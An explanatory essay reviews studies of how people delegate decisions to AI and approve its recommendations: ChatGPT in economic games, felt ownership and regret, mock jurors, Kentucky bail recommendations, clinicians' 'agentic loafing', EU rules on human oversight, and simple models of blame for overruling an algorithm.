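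The participants don't seem to have been punishing the other person for delegating, since they weren't significantly more considerate when a random draw put ChatGPT in charge than when she had chosen to use it. They said they expected less trustworthy and cooperative behaviour from AI, and cared less about equality when it was deciding. The borrowers in the loan game, however, objected to lenders who had delegated.

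Players' low expectations of ChatGPT were partly wrong, as it always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and made more generous offers than people did. Knowing this might not have made the players kinder, because a partner who always cooperates is easy to exploit. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an evolutionary model in which individuals became less cooperative when they perceived the automated agents around them as cooperative enough.

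Dvorak and colleagues' results are less informative about whether people delegate in order to be selfish. Players who used ChatGPT couldn't tell it what to do in a particular game, and those who delegated in the prisoner's dilemma gave up the chance to betray their partner. They may have hoped ChatGPT would make a selfish decision so that they didn't have to, but they may also have wanted to save effort, since people who decided for themselves had to write a short justification.

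Players delegated 38% of decisions to ChatGPT when the other player would know and 41% when it was secret. The difference is small, but they had a good reason to prefer secrecy. When players couldn't tell whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved as though they were dealing with a person, even though they expected many others to delegate. A rule requiring people to disclose their use of AI may therefore lead others to treat them less fairly, which gives them a reason to break the rule.

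## Do people own a decision that a machine recommended and they approved?

Observers see a decision as less the approver's own when a machine did more of the work. There is much less evidence about how approvers feel. Their behavior suggests that they often refuse a recommendation, but that it can change their decisions even when it gives them almost no new information.

A manager who approves four names that a program recommended for layoff keeps the right to decide, and is usually assigned the responsibility too. But her signature shows only that she could have refused. She may have read all thirty personnel files and agreed with all four choices, or she may have signed in ten seconds.

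### Feeling that a decision is one's own

In *Owning what one did not make*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish between feeling that something is one's own, feeling that one brought it about, and having to answer for it. In one of their examples, a manager who approves an email that a secretary drafted must answer for sending it. Hong and colleagues also cite research in which people felt little ownership of text that an AI had generated for them, but still declared themselves its authors.

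Psychologists call the feeling that something is one's own "psychological ownership". According to the theory that Hong and colleagues use, it grows when people control a thing, know it well and put something of themselves into it. A manager who reads the files and replaces two of the four names does all three, so under this theory she would feel that the final list is partly hers, whereas a manager who signs it unread would not. This is only a prediction, since Hong and colleagues collected no data.

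Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, tested how such decisions look from outside. They had 300 adults read about a legal recommendation that turned out badly because it gave too little weight to mitigating information. In one version of the story, an AI only found and organised documents, and a human reviewer assessed the evidence and made the recommendation. In another, the AI recommended a decision and gave its reasons, but the reviewer could inspect the evidence and revise or reject the recommendation. In the last, the AI did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the result. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

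| | AI organised documents | AI recommended, reviewer could revise | AI analysed, reviewer confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's ownership of the decision | 5.66 | 4.70 | 3.88 |
| Reviewer's control | 5.07 | 3.94 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer's responsibility | 5.56 | 4.44 | 3.87 |
| AI's responsibility | 1.99 | 3.22 | 4.76 |

The stories produced part of this result. The ownership questions were about whether the decision reflected the reviewer's own judgment, and the reviewer in the last story exercised hardly any. Participants who gave low ratings may just have been describing what they had read. Liu and Li also point out that the stories changed the AI's role, the reviewer's authority and her opportunities to intervene at once, so we can't tell which of these mattered.

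Two-thirds of the total fall in participants' ratings of the reviewer's responsibility (1.12 of 1.69 points) came between the first two versions. In the second version, the reviewer approved an AI's recommendation instead of making her own, but she could still inspect the evidence and reject the recommendation. Observers may therefore blame people less for failing to stop a bad decision than for thinking of it.

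In the bank studies, by contrast, people gave an employee more of the responsibility when her teammate was an AI. But the AI in those studies replaced a colleague, whereas in Liu and Li's stories it took over more and more of the reviewer's own work. Liu and Li's participants were also judging a fictional person, so their ratings measure how responsible other people considered the reviewer, who might have felt far more or far less responsible herself.

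### Regret after asking a machine

Regret is indirect evidence of felt responsibility, because people tend to regret outcomes they see as their own doing. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked 245 people in the UK to imagine that they had just joined a consulting firm and had to write a market analysis. In the story, they asked either an AI tool or a senior analyst for help and used the advice, but the client was disappointed with the report. People who imagined asking the AI reported 0.89 points more regret on a five-point scale than those who imagined asking the analyst.

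If people felt less responsible when they used a machine than when they took a colleague's advice, we would have expected them to regret using the machine less. Kornowicz and colleagues report that participants blamed the technology less than they blamed people, which may have left them with more of the blame. But someone can regret asking the wrong adviser without feeling that the advice was her own. One participant, for example, wrote that a senior analyst might have given her better and more personal guidance.

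Using the AI added 1.14 points of regret at a firm where colleagues usually asked an analyst, but only about 0.62 where they usually asked an AI. A manager whose whole company uses the layoff program may therefore regret a bad list less than the first manager to try it.

Nobody in these stories rejected the AI's advice, so we can't tell whether a manager would feel worse about following a bad recommendation or overruling a good one. The researchers also decided which adviser each participant had asked, and people may feel differently about a choice they made themselves.

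### When a judge and an AI disagree

In Japan, citizens sit with professional judges in serious criminal trials and help decide the sentence. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, asked people to imagine being jurors in such a trial. A judge and an AI disagreed, one recommending prison and the other a suspended sentence. Participants then gave their own view on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

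One experiment was about a woman who had strangled her husband, and the other was about a man who had killed his mother. Watamura and colleagues expected participants to side with the judge when there were mitigating circumstances, because people often think an AI can't understand feelings. But it made no significant difference whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison. The circumstances mattered much more. The average answer was 3.43 when the husband had been violent and 5.20 when he had only been chronically ill. It was 3.64 when the mother had terminal cancer and wanted to die, and 5.98 when the son was angry that his family wanted him to move out.

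Watamura and colleagues conclude that participants gave the judge and the AI equal weight. But the results would look the same if participants had ignored both. No group decided without advice, so we can't tell how much influence either had. The researchers also excluded about half the participants in each experiment for failing attention checks.

These jurors had to form their own view, because they couldn't agree with both advisers. A manager who receives a single list can sign it without forming one. Showing her two conflicting lists might make her think harder, but these experiments didn't test this, because nobody in them received only one recommendation.

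### Bail decisions in Kentucky

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 real decisions. After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer telephones a judge, who decides within a few minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. In early 2011, the officer could tell the judge whether a points-based checklist put the defendant at low, moderate or high risk of missing court or being arrested again. That June, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Officers still calculated risk the same way, and a judge who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

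Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law raised this share by about 15 percentage points. Judges' treatment of high-risk defendants hardly changed.

However, the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which they had previously been free to ignore, so some of the increase might have come from the risk levels rather than the recommendation. To separate the two, Albright looked at defendants near the line between moderate risk (up to 13 points) and high risk (14 or more). Before the law, being just below this line rather than just above it raised a defendant's chance of release without money bail by 6.5 percentage points. Afterwards, the difference was 12.7 percentage points. The extra 6.2 percentage points must come from the recommendation, or from judges who started to use the risk levels only when the law required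 it.

The line between low and moderate risk helps to show how many judges did that, because the recommendation was the same on both sides of it. Crossing this line changed the chance of lenient bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. Judges therefore seem to have used the risk levels in about 80% of cases (7.9 / 9.9) even before they had to. If R is the effect of the recommendation and L is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", both in percentage points, then

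R = 6.2 − 0.2L.

L is at most about 8.1 percentage points, because 80% of it can't exceed the 6.5-point difference that existed before the law. R is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Compared with the 16% of defendants with a score of 14 whom judges released, this means the recommendation made lenient decisions about 30% to 40% more likely in these marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, gives an earlier figure of 50%. In Albright's later version, that figure is the unadjusted estimate for all low- and moderate-risk cases.

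### Shared blame or better information?

Albright thinks judges followed the recommendation because they expected to share the blame for mistakes. She told McKay that after the law, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". A judge's mistake is visible when someone she releases commits a crime, but not when she jails someone who would have committed none.

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20% chance that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if she releases him without bail, and that she would lose 10 units of reputation if he did. Her average loss from releasing him is therefore 2 units. If she sets bail, there is a 50% chance that he can't pay and stays in jail, in which case she would lose 3 units. Her average loss is then only 1.5 units, so she sets bail. Now suppose that a recommendation to release him would shift 30% of the blame to the legislature.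 Her average loss from releasing him falls to 1.4 units (0.2 × 7), so she releases him, although she still thinks the risk is 20%.

The rival explanation is that judges released more people because they learned something about the defendants from the risk score. To test this, Albright looked at people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. A judge hardly needs a score to see that such people are low-risk, yet the share released without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. This is hard to explain if the recommendation only gave judges information.

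But the judges may have had reasons other than blame. Some may have felt they ought to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for refusing. Albright had records of what the judges decided, but not of what they thought. A layoff program might also protect a manager from blame less than a law protects a judge, because the company that sold the program has less authority than an elected legislature.

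After the law, judges still demanded money bail from about 54% of the defendants recommended for release without it. The American Constitution Society (2018) also found that judges in Kentucky and Virginia differed greatly in how closely they followed such recommendations, and that reforms based on them had little or no effect on incarceration. By Albright's figures, the recommendation changed the decision for about one in seven low- and moderate-risk defendants. A judge could therefore be right that she usually decides for herself and still not know which of her decisions the recommendation had changed.

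### Do doctors let AI decide without admitting it?

In *Agentic Loafing*, Issa, Petani and Glavas (2026) suggest that some clinicians have gone much further than Kentucky's judges. They use the term for clinicians intentionally letting AI systems make decisions without examining whether they should. The clinician's name is still on the diagnosis, but she only approves what the AI decided.

They propose three reasons for this: hospitals reward speed more than scrutiny; responsibility is spread so thinly among developers, doctors and hospitals that nobody feels it; and a number on a screen makes a decision look objective. Issa and colleagues argue that accountability can then disappear, because clinicians can blame the AI when things go wrong and take the credit when they go well.

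This is a hypothesis, since the evidence for it is 11 podcast episodes and eight documents, such as white papers. The guests included professors, executives and consultants. One described how people screening patients come to trust an AI that is usually right, and just "tick, tick, tick". The guests may know hospitals well, but Issa and colleagues did not observe any clinicians making decisions, so we can't tell from their study how common the behaviour is.

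They do cite an experiment in which health professionals' accuracy fell from 71% to 66% when an AI gave them recommendations with confidence scores. But a doctor could rely too much on an AI, accept its wrong diagnosis, and still feel entirely responsible for the decision. The claim that accountability disappears also fits poorly with the mock-juror studies, in which at least half of the jurors usually held the radiologist liable.

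Researchers could test the hypothesis by secretly inserting errors into an AI's recommendations and checking whether clinicians catch them. They could then ask the clinicians how far each decision was their own, before telling some that it had turned out well and others that it had turned out badly. If clinicians disowned only the bad outcomes, that would support Issa and colleagues' suspicion about blame and credit.

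### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

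These requirements do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026 (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists human oversight among the postponed duties. The requirements are now due to apply on December 2, 2027 to systems used in areas such as workforce management, law enforcement and the administration of justice, and on August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

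The rules due in December 2027 will cover systems that companies use to decide whom to dismiss, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). But if the manager's employer starts using its layoff program before then, the rules will generally apply to the program only if its design later changes significantly. In the meantime, the employer must take steps to help its staff understand AI. Before the Omnibus, it had to ensure that they understood AI well enough.

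Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, express their view and contest the decision. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, but these were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

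The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a human signature, since they can then argue that Article 22 doesn't apply. The EU's Court of Justice made that argument harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. The case was not about layoffs, but Article 22 might therefore still apply to an employer even if a manager signed the program's list.

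### What a reviewer needs

Neither article says how long a review should take. The better a program is, the harder it is to justify the time. Suppose a program makes one mistake in every 200 recommendations and checking each one properly takes 15 minutes. A reviewer would have to work 50 hours, on average, to find one mistake. It would be understandable if she stopped looking, and Issa and colleagues think that systems just reliable enough to cause this are the most dangerous.

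Telling people they are responsible may not keep them alert. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research in which people generally accepted responsibility when operating a self-driving car. But the more they trusted the car, the less likely they were to stay aware enough to take over in an emergency.

A reviewer also needs information that lets her judge the recommendation, preferably including some that the program lacks. But such information doesn't ensure good decisions. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* describes bail judges who saw an algorithm's risk scores, the details behind them, and information the algorithm didn't use, such as a defendant's mental health. They overrode 12% of its recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of those to detain high-risk ones. These judges clearly felt free to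 refuse, but 90% of them did worse than the algorithm.

The judges may have cared about things the algorithm wasn't designed to predict. Even so, a reviewer who doesn't know how often she is right and how often the program is can't tell when to overrule it. If Bao and colleagues' confidence model also applies to approving recommendations, a manager who doubts herself because other people's jobs are at stake may approve a list she should reject.

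The power to refuse also depends on how much effort refusing takes. A Kentucky judge needed only a few words to do it. If a company asks its manager for a two-page justification whenever she removes a name from a list, but only a click to approve the list, the extra work discourages her from using her authority to refuse. The company could instead ask her to explain both kinds of decision. Liu and Li suggest testing similar measures, such as documented review steps and explanations that the reviewer can edit.

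### How blame affects the choice to overrule

Making reviewers answer for mistakes can lead them either to defer or to overrule, depending on which mistakes they expect people to blame them for. Suppose the manager disagrees with the program about one employee, and exactly one of them is right. Let p be the probability, in her view, that she is. If she follows the program and it is wrong, she will suffer F units of blame. If she overrules it and she is wrong, she will suffer O units. On average, following therefore costs her pF, and overruling costs her (1 − p)O. If she only wants to avoid blame, she will overrule the program when

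p > O / (O + F).

If people blame a reviewer equally for wrongly overruling a program and for wrongly following it, she will overrule it whenever she thinks she is more likely to be right. If they blame her three times as much for wrongly overruling it, she needs to be more than 75% sure. If they blame her three times as much for wrongly following it, she only needs to be more than 25% sure. Mock jurors were harsher towards a radiologist who had missed something that an AI flagged, which suggests that people often blame reviewers more for wrongly overruling a program than for wrongly following it.

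Elections seem to have a similar effect on bail judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and how often defendants broke their release conditions changed little. The judges may have followed the algorithm to protect themselves from blame, or they may just have wanted to look tough on crime, in which case they might have detained the same people without a recommendation.

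A rule that doubles the manager's blame for every mistake doubles both O and F, so it doesn't change how sure she needs to be, but it does give her more reason to check the list before she decides. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (Xiao, 2026) models this incentive for doctors who can either confirm an AI's diagnosis in five minutes or make their own in ten. In the main example, the error rate is 10% when the doctor confirms the AI's diagnosis and 5% when she makes her own. Each error causes a loss of 2,000 units of money, so making her own diagnosis prevents an average loss of 100 units. If the extra effort is as bad for her as losing 60 units, she will make it only if she bears more than 60% of any loss.

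In Xiao's example, the company does best by making doctors bear 40% of the loss, because it can treat more patients with fewer doctors when they confirm the AI's diagnoses. The company therefore has a doctor approve every diagnosis but gives the doctor too little reason to examine any of them.

Xiao's model is a calculation and doesn't show how doctors actually behave. It also assumes that a careful doctor is more accurate than the AI. If the AI were more accurate, making doctors bear more of the loss would give them even more reason to confirm its diagnosis. Greater liability would then reduce errors without making doctors' judgment more independent.

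An employer that wants its manager to form her own view could have her write down four names before she sees the program's list. Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result, so writing her list first might also protect the manager from blame. She could honestly regard the choice as her own where the two lists agreed, and she would know which files to read again where they differed. But she would first have to read all thirty files, which the program was supposed to spare her.
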